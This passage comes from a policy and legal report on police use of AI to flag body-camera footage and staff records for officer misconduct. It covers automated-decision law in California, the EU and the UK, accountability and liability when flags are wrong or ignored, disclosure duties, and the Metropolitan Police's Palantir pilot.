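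| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Yes, unless the score largely determines the result | Consider the evidence, with the authority and competence to change the result |
| EU AI Act employment duties, from December 2027 | No, because other duties still apply | Understand the system's limits and be able to override it |
| UK data protection law | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Take a real part in the decision |
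| Police conduct rules in England and Wales | Only after the required disciplinary process | Assess, investigate and decide on the evidence |

The California law is the most specific about discipline. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. It defines such systems to include software that produces a score or classification to assist a human decision, so it probably covers footage flags that feed into discipline. The law applies to cities, counties and "any other governmental entity", with no exemption for police. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text.

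If a department relies "primarily" on the software's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the department may not use it for discipline.

A supervisor who reads only the software's summary probably wouldn't meet this standard, because the summary is part of the output. Watching the recording might be enough, even without interviewing anyone. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", according to a June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The final law requires only corroboration, which could encourage a reviewer to look for evidence that supports the flag and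 pay less attention to evidence against it.

The statute also does not define "primarily relies," as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. A department could argue that the software only chose which recording to watch and that the sergeant relied on the video. That would often be true, and the department would then have no duty under this law to tell the officer about the software, because the notice requirement also depends on primary reliance.

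The burden of proof helps officers somewhat. In an enforcement case, once someone shows that the employer used the software to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the law. But employees cannot sue under the statute themselves. Only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce it, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A union contract can also waive the law if it does so explicitly and includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

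Newsom signed a second law, AB 1883, that limits what the software may look for. Employers, including police departments, may not use AI surveillance tools to infer an employee's emotional state (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Software could still search a transcript for slurs. A tool that flags an officer for sounding angry would probably be unlawful. One that rates "disrespect" from tone of voice could lead to a dispute over whether disrespect is an emotion. The law does not prohibit tools that an employer uses to ensure safety, and a department might try to rely on that wording.

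In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissal clearly has such effects, and suspension probably does too. There are exceptions, such as where national law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. European regulators say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

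The EU's Court of Justice made this rule harder to evade in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer credit. By the same reasoning, a disciplinary process might count as automated even if a sergeant signs each decision, if sergeants nearly always follow the software. A police force could defend itself by showing that reviewers watch the recordings and often reject flags.

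The EU's AI Act classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, even if a person makes every decision. Its employment duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027. A police force that used such a tool would then have to tell officers and their representatives beforehand, keep the system's logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. Seattle started without the union's knowledge, which would break the requirement to give notice.

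The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover software that examines only the words in a transcript. California's law is not limited to biometric data, so it would probably cover a tool that inferred an officer's emotions from a transcript.

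The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and the organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. The new rules allow more automated decisions than the old ones, but for significant decisions people must be able to make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act leaves plenty of room to argue over what counts as meaningful, for example when a supervisor clears 50 flags in ten minutes, which is hardly enough time to watch the footage.

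Police in England and Wales have further protection under the Police (Conduct) Regulations 2020. Someone acting for the force assesses how serious the allegation is, and the officer receives written notice if it will be investigated. An investigator gathers the evidence, and the people who conduct a misconduct meeting or hearing decide on the balance of probabilities. A flag could start this process but not replace any of it. These rules would probably protect an accused officer more than data protection law would, because they require people to investigate the allegation as well as approve the result.

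### What an officer needs to contest a flag

An officer challenging a case that began with a flag needs the full recording, the reason the software flagged it, the software's error rates, and details of how the department treated similar cases.

The full recording and footage from other officers at the scene matter most. A second camera may show that the person was free to walk away, or that the officer's hand never went into a pocket. Access can be limited to viewing in the employer's office, and watching a video once there is poor preparation for a dispute about two seconds of it. After Jim Rogers died following his arrest by Pittsburgh police in 2021, the city disciplined eight officers and let them and their union watch the footage in a conference room at headquarters, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry. The union wanted copies so that its use-of-force expert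 could study them before arbitration.

A department can also delete footage before anyone knows it matters. The Illinois General Assembly's *50 ILCS 706/10-20* sets a 90-day retention period for body-camera recordings. If software flags a recording on day 85 and a sergeant watches it two weeks later, footage from the other cameras may already be gone. The department should preserve every recording of the encounter as soon as the software flags one.

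The officer also needs to know why the software selected the recording. If the reason was the word "dead", the officer can quickly show that he was talking about a battery. If a classifier added up the weights of hundreds of phrases, the department could list the phrases that raised the score most. The earlier version of California's bill would have given employees the specific output, the name of the product and its vendor, and any completed impact assessment. The final law lets an employee request only a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data, and only if the employer primarily used the software to make the decision.

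The union may be able to get more information by asking on the officer's behalf. In a 2025 complaint about a body-camera policy for jails in Los Angeles County, the union PPOA cited state labour-board decisions under which unions are presumptively entitled to information they need to represent members on discipline. A request for the software's test results would fit that principle, though a department might object that the vendor's contract makes them confidential. The department could avoid this dispute by refusing to buy software on those terms.

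Error rates matter more when the department relies on the software's output as evidence. If three people watched a clear recording of an officer using a slur, it doesn't matter that most of the software's other flags were false. But if the department relied on an automatic transcript to identify who used the slur, the officer needs to know how often the software confuses speakers. The rates should come from similar footage, because an average over quiet traffic stops would reveal little about the software's accuracy on a recording of four people shouting.

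Error rates could also show that the selection was unfair. If officers in one precinct receive twice as many false flags as officers elsewhere, reviewers will watch more of their footage and find more of their actual violations. This disparity could support an argument for a lighter penalty, or for checking other precincts before punishing anyone, though it wouldn't prove an officer innocent.

To compare cases, the officer needs anonymised outcomes for the same violation, including cases that began with complaints or random audits. Past leniency can make it much harder for a department to show just cause. In the first half of 2025, NYPD commands imposed command discipline for 8 of the 305 unlawful stops that auditors sent back to them. In a city with just-cause arbitration, an officer suspended for one such stop could cite the 297 that did not lead to command discipline. The department would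 have a stronger case if it had first warned officers that it would enforce the rule more strictly, and then done so regardless of how each violation was found.

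## Who answers when a flag leads to a wrong result?

A mistaken flag can lead a department to punish an officer who did nothing wrong, and a department can also ignore a flag that was right. By the time either mistake is discovered, a vendor, a police chief, a supervisor and perhaps an auditor have had some part in it, and each can blame one of the others.

### Accountability, harm and liability

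Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court or parliament. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on those responsible. The NYPD Monitor similarly reports to a judge who can order changes.

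This definition excludes several things a department might offer as accountability. A sergeant who writes down reasons for clearing a flag isn't accountable for the decision if nobody can question the sergeant about it. Publishing the number of flags isn't enough either because transparency doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum, as Bovens points out. Consulting residents before buying the software may lead to a better purchase, but it isn't accountability, which concerns what officials have already done.

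Accountability also differs from causing harm. Suppose a reviewer watches every recording, hears the officer's explanation and upholds a flag, but every camera missed a crucial detail. The reviewer has helped cause a wrongful punishment but can still justify the decision. A sergeant who clears a flag without watching the recording has done the review badly, even if the officer turns out to be innocent.

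Legal liability is also different from the duty to explain what went wrong. A city may pay to settle a lawsuit without any official giving an explanation. A chief who buys useless software owes the city council an explanation even if nobody has grounds to sue.

### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, what they knew and how free they were to act differently, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

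*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that data-driven systems strengthen four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in the 1990s: many hands, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for its failures. In footage review, bugs are an especially tempting excuse because some errors are unavoidable. A vendor can still measure how often errors occur, and a police chief can decide how far to rely on the output. The software's fallibility may explain a false flag, but the failure to catch it needs a separate explanation.

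Blame may also fall on the person closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, by putting the blame on a person who had limited control over it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. The clogged pipe behind the first failure had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made the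 accident worse, but she objects that the public story blamed them out of proportion to the control they had.

A sergeant who upholds a false flag could be in the same position if the screen shows only a label and a line of transcript, and the sergeant has two minutes for each decision. But the comparison is limited, because a reviewer can usually watch the recording, while the operators had no gauge to read. The New York supervisors approved almost every stop without any software misleading them. A reviewer who had the evidence, enough time and the freedom to reject the flag deserves much of the blame.

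The nearest human may also be the officer on the street. When the Monitor reported in February 2025 on unlawful stops by the NYPD's specialised units, Patrick Hendry, president of the Police Benevolent Association, said that officers had borne most of the blame and punishment for a problem they didn't create. He wanted the Monitor to focus on management and supervisors, as Rayman and Parascandola reported in *NYPD cops in anti-gun units still making disproportionate number of illegal stops* (2025). Donna Lieberman of the New York Civil Liberties Union blamed Mayor Eric Adams, saying he had given the units "carte blanche". The Monitor wrote that the department must hold supervisors and commands accountable if they kept failing to address unlawful stops.

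Hendry's claim about punishment is doubtful, because commands rarely discipline officers for the unlawful stops auditors identify. His argument would also move scrutiny away from the PBA's own members, since sergeants and lieutenants have separate unions. But he is right that management shares the blame. An officer whose sergeant approves every stop has some reason to think the stops are lawful, and commanders decide which units to send and what to reward. None of this excuses an officer who knows a stop is unlawful.

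### Duties, role by role

A department can prevent some of this confusion by deciding, before it starts using the software, what the person in each role must do and which records would show that they hadn't done it.

| Role | Controls | Main duties | Answers to | Record that would show a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its updates and its documentation | Measure accuracy on realistic footage and tell every customer about errors | The department, through the contract | Test results for each version, and the dates on which the vendor learned of errors and disclosed them |
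| Chief | Purchase, thresholds and staffing | Buy a tested tool and provide enough reviewers for its flags | The mayor, council or other governing body | The purchase file, threshold changes and number of unread flags |
| Supervisor | The finding and the reasons for it | Watch the evidence and explain the decision | Commanders and auditors | The viewing log and written finding |
| Auditor | The selection and re-examination of reviews | Check clearances as well as findings against officers | The chief, and preferably an outside body | The sampling list, disagreements and follow-up |
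| City or court | Authorisation, funding or orders | Set conditions and check whether the department meets them | Voters, or a higher court | The authorisation, its conditions and the date of the last check |

These duties overlap on purpose. A sergeant's failure to watch a recording doesn't excuse a chief who knew sergeants had no time to watch. Police can also answer to civilian boards. R Street's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* recommends that trained staff make the final judgements and that these boards provide independent oversight of policy.

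The department should not rely on the vendor to keep the records. Tassone, Truleo's chief executive, said in PopSci's *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for ‘professionalism’* that the software runs in the police department's own cloud environment and that his company has no access to the information. He said no court could compel Truleo to hand anything over "because we don't keep anything." This protects the privacy of people in the recordings, but if the department deletes a flag, the vendor may have no copy, and nobody could later establish what the software had flagged.

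### An invented case: the misheard transcript

Suppose an officer tells a frightened man, "I'm not going to hit you." The transcript omits "not", and the software flags a threat. A sergeant reads the transcript and watches a ten-second clip in which a passing truck drowns out the missing word. A captain suspends the officer for ten days on the sergeant's recommendation. Weeks later, the union obtains a colleague's recording in which the whole sentence is clear.

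The sergeant answers for the finding, because another recording existed and the sergeant never looked for it. The captain answers for imposing a penalty without asking what the sergeant had watched. The vendor's responsibility depends on what it told the department. At the error rate of the New York transcripts, a six-word sentence would contain nearly two mistakes on average, so one missing word is not surprising. If the vendor disclosed a rate like that, the chief should have told sergeants not to rely on transcripts. If it quoted a much lower rate measured on quiet recordings, it misled the department.

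Responsibility also depends on workload. Forty flagged recordings of 14 minutes each take more than nine hours to watch. If the chief expected the sergeant to review them in an afternoon, the chief should answer for creating the conditions for the mistake.

After the appeal, the department and the vendor could easily both avoid responsibility. The department restores the officer's pay and closes the case, and the vendor replies that a person should have checked the transcript. Nobody looks for other officers punished because of similar errors. A better procedure would require someone outside the command to report why nobody caught the mistake, and then re-examine other findings that relied on the same software's transcripts.

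### An invented case: the dismissed flag

In March, software correctly flags a recording in which an officer slams a handcuffed man against a car. The sergeant clears the flag after two minutes and writes "no issue". In September, the same officer breaks a handcuffed woman's arm.

The officer answers for both acts of force, and the sergeant for the decision in March. Investigators should judge that decision by what the recording showed then. The decision would have been just as bad if nobody had been injured in September. A department that examines clearances only after an injury will miss most of the careless ones.

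The auditor may have done nothing wrong, because an audit of a random 5% of cleared flags has a 95% chance of missing this one. The chief should explain why 5% was enough for flags about force. Without a proper finding in March, the department lost its best chance to intervene, though nobody can be certain that such a finding would have protected the woman. The officer might have ignored an instruction or returned from a short suspension unchanged.

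The sergeant's clearance can hide the failure because, with no adverse finding, the officer's file shows no history of force and commanders can truthfully say that nobody warned them. The department therefore needs to keep the flag, the viewing log and the reviewer's name even when the reviewer clears the officer. Investigators should have access to these records, but commanders should not treat a cleared flag as a mark against the officer.

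### An invented case: the stop nobody flagged

Three officers surround a teenager in a stairwell, search his pockets and let him go after ten minutes. They say very little. One of them labels the recording Level 2, and its score falls below the threshold. Nobody watches the recording, and the boy doesn't complain.

The officers should answer for the stop and the false label, but nobody knows to question them. A missed stop alone does not prove that the vendor or chief failed, because the illustrative tool from earlier sections misses 27 of every 100 problem recordings, and any team with limited hours will leave some footage unwatched. The vendor is at fault if it concealed the miss rate or never measured it. The chief is at fault if the department treats unflagged recordings as free of problems or does not review a random sample to estimate how much the software misses.

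In this case nobody answers for the event because no forum learns of it. But the city council can still question the chief about how often such events are missed. If a random sample suggests that 2% of unflagged recordings contain hidden stops, the council can ask what the department will do about them, even though it can't identify the boy in the stairwell. If an auditor finds his recording, the department should tell him that the officers broke the law, because he may not know.

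### When ignoring flags could make a city liable

The woman in the second invented case could sue in federal court under Section 1983, a civil rights statute. The officer might claim qualified immunity, which blocks damages unless existing law clearly prohibited the conduct. A city cannot claim that immunity, but the US Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a plaintiff suing a city must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A city isn't liable merely because it employed the person who violated someone's rights.

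Failing to deal with a problem can sometimes count as a policy. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the Court held that a city can be liable for inadequate training if the failure reflects deliberate indifference to people's rights. Lower courts apply similar reasoning to supervision and discipline. Carelessness is not enough. A plaintiff who relied on ignored flags would generally need to prove that:

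- an officer violated the Constitution
- the city's policymakers knew, or had obvious reason to know, that violations of this kind were likely
- their response was so inadequate that it amounted to a choice to let the violations continue
- that choice caused the plaintiff's injury.

No American court appears to have decided whether a software flag gives a city the notice required for liability. Cases about civilian complaints suggest arguments on both sides. In *Beck v. City of Pittsburgh* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a jury could infer from several similar complaints against an officer that the police chief knew or should have known about his violence, although the city had not disciplined the officer over them. In *Brooks v. Scheib* (1987), another appeals court rejected a claim against Atlanta because the plaintiff had not shown that earlier complaints against the officer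 had any merit.

An unread flag is weaker evidence than a complaint. A complainant says something happened, while the software has only found a pattern that may be innocent. Where violations are rare, most flags are false, so a single flag should rarely be enough to put a city on notice. Hundreds of unread flags for use of force would be more serious, particularly if reviewers had confirmed a large share of the flags they did read.

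A sergeant's knowledge doesn't automatically count as the city's. If the sergeant in the invented case saw the violation in March and ignored it, the woman would still have to connect the sergeant's inaction to the people who set policy. She might do that by showing that sergeants routinely cleared violent recordings and that the chief had received reports about the practice.

The earlier problem also has to resemble the later one. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row, after New Orleans prosecutors withheld a blood test. A jury awarded him $14 million for the office's failure to train its prosecutors, but the Supreme Court overturned the award five to four in *Connick v. Thompson* (2011). Louisiana courts had reversed four convictions in the decade before Thompson's trial because the same office had withheld evidence, but none of those cases involved the same kind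 of evidence. By this reasoning, many flags for profanity would do little to show that a city had been warned about officers injuring people.

A sustained record of violations can meet the standard. The court in *Floyd* found New York City deliberately indifferent to unlawful stops, partly because the city had been on notice of the problem since at least 1999, when the state attorney general published a study of the stops. The Monitor's audits give much better notice of current problems than raw flags could, because legal experts have already watched the recordings.

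Vendors' advertising could also be used in a lawsuit. After Memphis police officers fatally beat Tyre Nichols in January 2023, Tassone told Fox News that Truleo would prevent something like that, because commanders would have data alerting them to "a deterioration of professionalism." Nobody has tested that claim, but a plaintiff could quote it against a department that bought the product and left its alerts unread.

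If courts treat flags as notice, some chiefs may avoid buying the software or set the threshold so high that it produces few flags. Vallejo cancelled its contract while flags were waiting for review, though nothing shows that fear of liability was the reason. If courts never treat flags as notice, a department can ignore them with little legal risk. Courts would do better to judge how a department responds to its flags. A department that reads the most serious flags first, reviews as many as its staff can handle and records why it chose its threshold has good evidence that it isn't indifferent, even if it misses a recording that later proves important.

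### Flags about officers who testify

An ignored flag may also affect a criminal defendant. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence and could change the result. *Giglio v. United States* (1972) confirmed that this includes evidence undermining a witness's credibility. In its report on a common disclosure policy for five police agencies in Douglas County, Kansas, The Lawrence Times (2022) described such evidence as information that could make a jury question a witness's truthfulness.

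The Supreme Court made clear in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) that a prosecutor's duty to disclose covers evidence known only to the police, so a prosecutor can breach it without ever having heard of the flagged recording. ACTL's *Brady Giglio Guide for Prosecutors* (2024) says that most violations are unintentional and lists among the causes an investigating agency's failure to pass information to the prosecutor. Flagging software gives a department another place to overlook that information. Police Chief Magazine advises agencies deploying new technology to analyse whether the new system could hold material that helps the defence.

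If reviewers checking a flag find that an officer deliberately labelled a detention as a casual conversation, prosecutors may well have to disclose the finding when the officer testifies about another stop, because it bears on the officer's honesty. A finding that the officer swore at a driver is much less relevant to whether to believe the officer's testimony.

Courts also don't appear to have settled whether prosecutors must disclose a flag that nobody has reviewed. Under *Brady*, a failure to disclose violates the Constitution only if there is a reasonable probability that the evidence would have changed the result. If most flags are wrong, a flag alone would rarely meet this test, but the recording behind it might. Some state laws go further. New York's discovery statute covers information that tends to undermine a prosecution witness, whether or not the prosecutor believes it, so a defence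 lawyer could argue that it covers an unreviewed flag.

A practical solution is to have someone watch the relevant recordings before the trial. Prosecutors could ask the department for open flags that concern the defendant's encounter or the officer's honesty. If an officer had ten such flags, watching the recordings would take a little over two hours at 14 minutes each. The prosecutor could then disclose what the recordings showed, and the judge could decide whether the jury should hear it.

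Officers have reason to worry about how prosecutors and chiefs use such information. *Brady's Blind Spot*, a law review article on police personnel files, explains that officers who can't testify also can't make arrests or do other work that might lead to court. Officers fear that chiefs and prosecutors will label them "Brady cops" to punish them without the protections of the disciplinary process. Putting officers on a Brady list because of unreviewed flags would bypass those protections and could end their careers. Disclosing a recording to one defendant is much easier to justify.

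### Who may see the flags

Most departments that use Truleo keep its results confidential, although Alameda has allowed the release of some findings. Tassone told ProPublica that police unions and department managers put pressure on departments not to disclose them. Nondisclosure agreements also cover much of the other research on footage. David Makin, who heads the laboratory at Washington State University, said such agreements prevented him from naming all the departments he worked with.

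The best argument for confidentiality is that a flag does not establish wrongdoing. If a city published the names of officers whom the illustrative tool had flagged, most entries would refer to recordings that showed nothing wrong. Officers could not easily repair the damage to their reputations, because a later clearance rarely attracts as much attention as the accusation. Supervisors may also coach officers more openly if the conversation will not be published. The recordings also contain private information about civilians, some of whom called the police during a crisis.

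These reasons support keeping individual flags confidential more than keeping the whole system secret. Christopher Schneider, a professor at Brandon University in Canada, told ProPublica he doubts that the tools will solve policing's problems if their findings remain secret. The public would not learn which officers had behaved badly or whether they had faced discipline.

Departments can also choose to release only the findings that help them. Police in Pullman, Washington, cited the university's analysis of 4,600 hours of video to claim that officers did not use force more often, or at higher levels, against minority suspects. The department provided no details of the study, according to ProPublica, so outsiders could not assess the claim. A department that publicly cites an analysis should publish enough of the method and results for others to check it.

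*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, by the Policing Project's researchers and their co-authors, calls for independent testing, democratic authorisation, and continuing transparency and public input. It also argues that the public should own body-camera footage as "civic data", so that people outside the police can use it for research and oversight. An outside team could then search for misconduct that the department's own software had missed, such as the stop in the stairwell.

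Wider access would increase the risk to civilians' privacy. The Policing Project separately urges lawmakers to prohibit police from using tools they adopted for accountability to conduct surveillance. Without such a rule, a department could buy software to check how officers treat people and then use it to find out where a particular person had been. Under public ownership, a city could still limit access to the recordings to approved researchers, who would work on a secure system and publish only their results.

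State law limits how much a department can keep secret. New York repealed its special confidentiality rule for police disciplinary records in 2020. In 2025, the state's highest court held that agencies could not make a blanket exception for unsubstantiated complaints, and had to consider whether releasing a particular record would invade someone's privacy. A journalist might use the same reasoning to request flags. The city could answer that an unreviewed score is not a complaint, and courts would have to decide how far the ruling's reasoning applies to flags.

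A workable compromise would give different people different access. The public would see error rates by the civilian's race, along with totals for how many recordings the software scanned, how many flags reviewers read, how many they upheld and what happened next. Auditors would see every flag. An officer would see flags about their own recordings, and a defendant could obtain the ones relevant to the case. This would protect most wrongly flagged officers from publicity while exposing a chief who left hundreds of flags unread.

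### The Metropolitan Police and Palantir

Most results are confidential, so it is hard to document discipline that began with a software flag. The fullest public account comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police (the Met) used software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, to examine staff records rather than body-camera footage. In a week-long operation called Project Galatasaray, the software analysed sickness records, overtime, expenses, building access and public complaints without officers' knowledge, according to Feldman's *Met could expand Palantir AI use after rogue officer crackdown* (2026).

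The table combines figures from The Justice Gap's *Met using Palantir AI to root out corrupt officers* (2026) and Antena 3's *Scotland Yard și-a spionat propriii polițiști cu AI de la Palantir*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage.

| Suspected misconduct | Officers | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the shift-rostering system | 98 | Assessment for misconduct |
| Abuse of the shift-rostering system | 500 | Prevention notice |
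| False claims about being in the office | 42 | Assessment for misconduct |
| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | 12 | Investigation for gross misconduct |
| Suspected membership, not confirmed | 30 | Prevention notice |

The force also made arrests over more serious allegations, including sexual assault and fraud. Feldman reported two and Antena 3 three.

These figures cover only officers the force took some action against. They leave out flags that reviewers rejected, so we can't tell from them how often the software was right. The 30 notices for suspected Freemasonry are troubling because the force issued them before confirming the suspicion. A prevention notice is much milder than dismissal, but it is still a consequence for the officer, and people who read it later might take it as evidence of wrongdoing.

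Staff records also suit this kind of search better than footage. If an officer claims to have been in the office but the building's records show no entry, the two sources conflict, and an investigator can look for an innocent explanation such as a faulty pass. A phrase in a transcript that resembles phrases from known stops is much more ambiguous. Even if most of the Met's flags were correct, that would be weak evidence of the accuracy of body-camera software.

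One case has ended in dismissal. James Deller led the Met's Special Constabulary, a force of about 1,200 volunteer officers. He had received a woman's intimate images on his personal phone through a WhatsApp feature that lets the recipient open them only once. In July and August 2025, he photographed them with his police phone and sent himself the copies. Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* says that investigators uncovered this with Palantir's system and the force's monitoring of work devices. It is unclear which of the two raised the first alert.

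The Met suspended Deller in May 2026, according to LBC's *Met's most senior special constable sacked after AI tool found sexual content*. An accelerated misconduct hearing on 9 October found that he had captured the images, and the force dismissed him without notice, according to UKNIP's *Senior Met Special Constabulary officer dismissed over intimate images*. The software helped find the evidence, and a hearing then decided what he had done. Departments promise the same division of work for body-camera flags, although photographs on a phone are far easier to interpret than most street encounters.

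The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, complained of "automated suspicion," warned members to be careful about carrying work phones off duty and considered legal action over officers' right to a private life, according to The Justice Gap. The Met's deputy commissioner, Matt Jukes, told a London Assembly committee in May that officers were not under any "additional surveillance in the workplace." He may have meant that the system used data the force already held, but combining an officer's shifts, expenses and movements can reveal much more than each record does separately. In *Met Palantir pilot*, Adshead (2026) identified gaps in transparency and staff consultation in the force's data protection assessment.

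The pilot also began without approval from the mayor's office. The Justice Gap reported that the Met's contract was worth £489,999, and that the office has to approve police contracts above £500,000. Nobody has shown that the force chose the price to avoid scrutiny, but a threshold based on cost is a poor way to decide whether elected officials should examine a system that can affect thousands of people's jobs.

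In May the mayor's office did block a separate £50 million deal that the Met had proposed with Palantir to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. It cited a "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules, according to LBC's *Sadiq Khan blocks £50m Met police deal with Palantir*. The force had seriously considered only one supplier and had not shown that the deal was good value. Palantir then sued the mayor's office.

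In June, the same office let the misconduct pilot continue for 12 months while the Met invited bids from other suppliers (Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, *شرطة لندن تمدّد تعاونها مع "بالانتير" رغم الجدل*, 2026). The Met's commissioner said the pilot had brought together data on 45,000 people. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that the London Assembly was still examining the arrangement in December, when it heard from Palantir and from the human rights group Liberty, which described low public trust in the force's AI. London has forums that can question the police about the software and an office that can refuse a contract, but they became involved after the force had already used the system on its officers.
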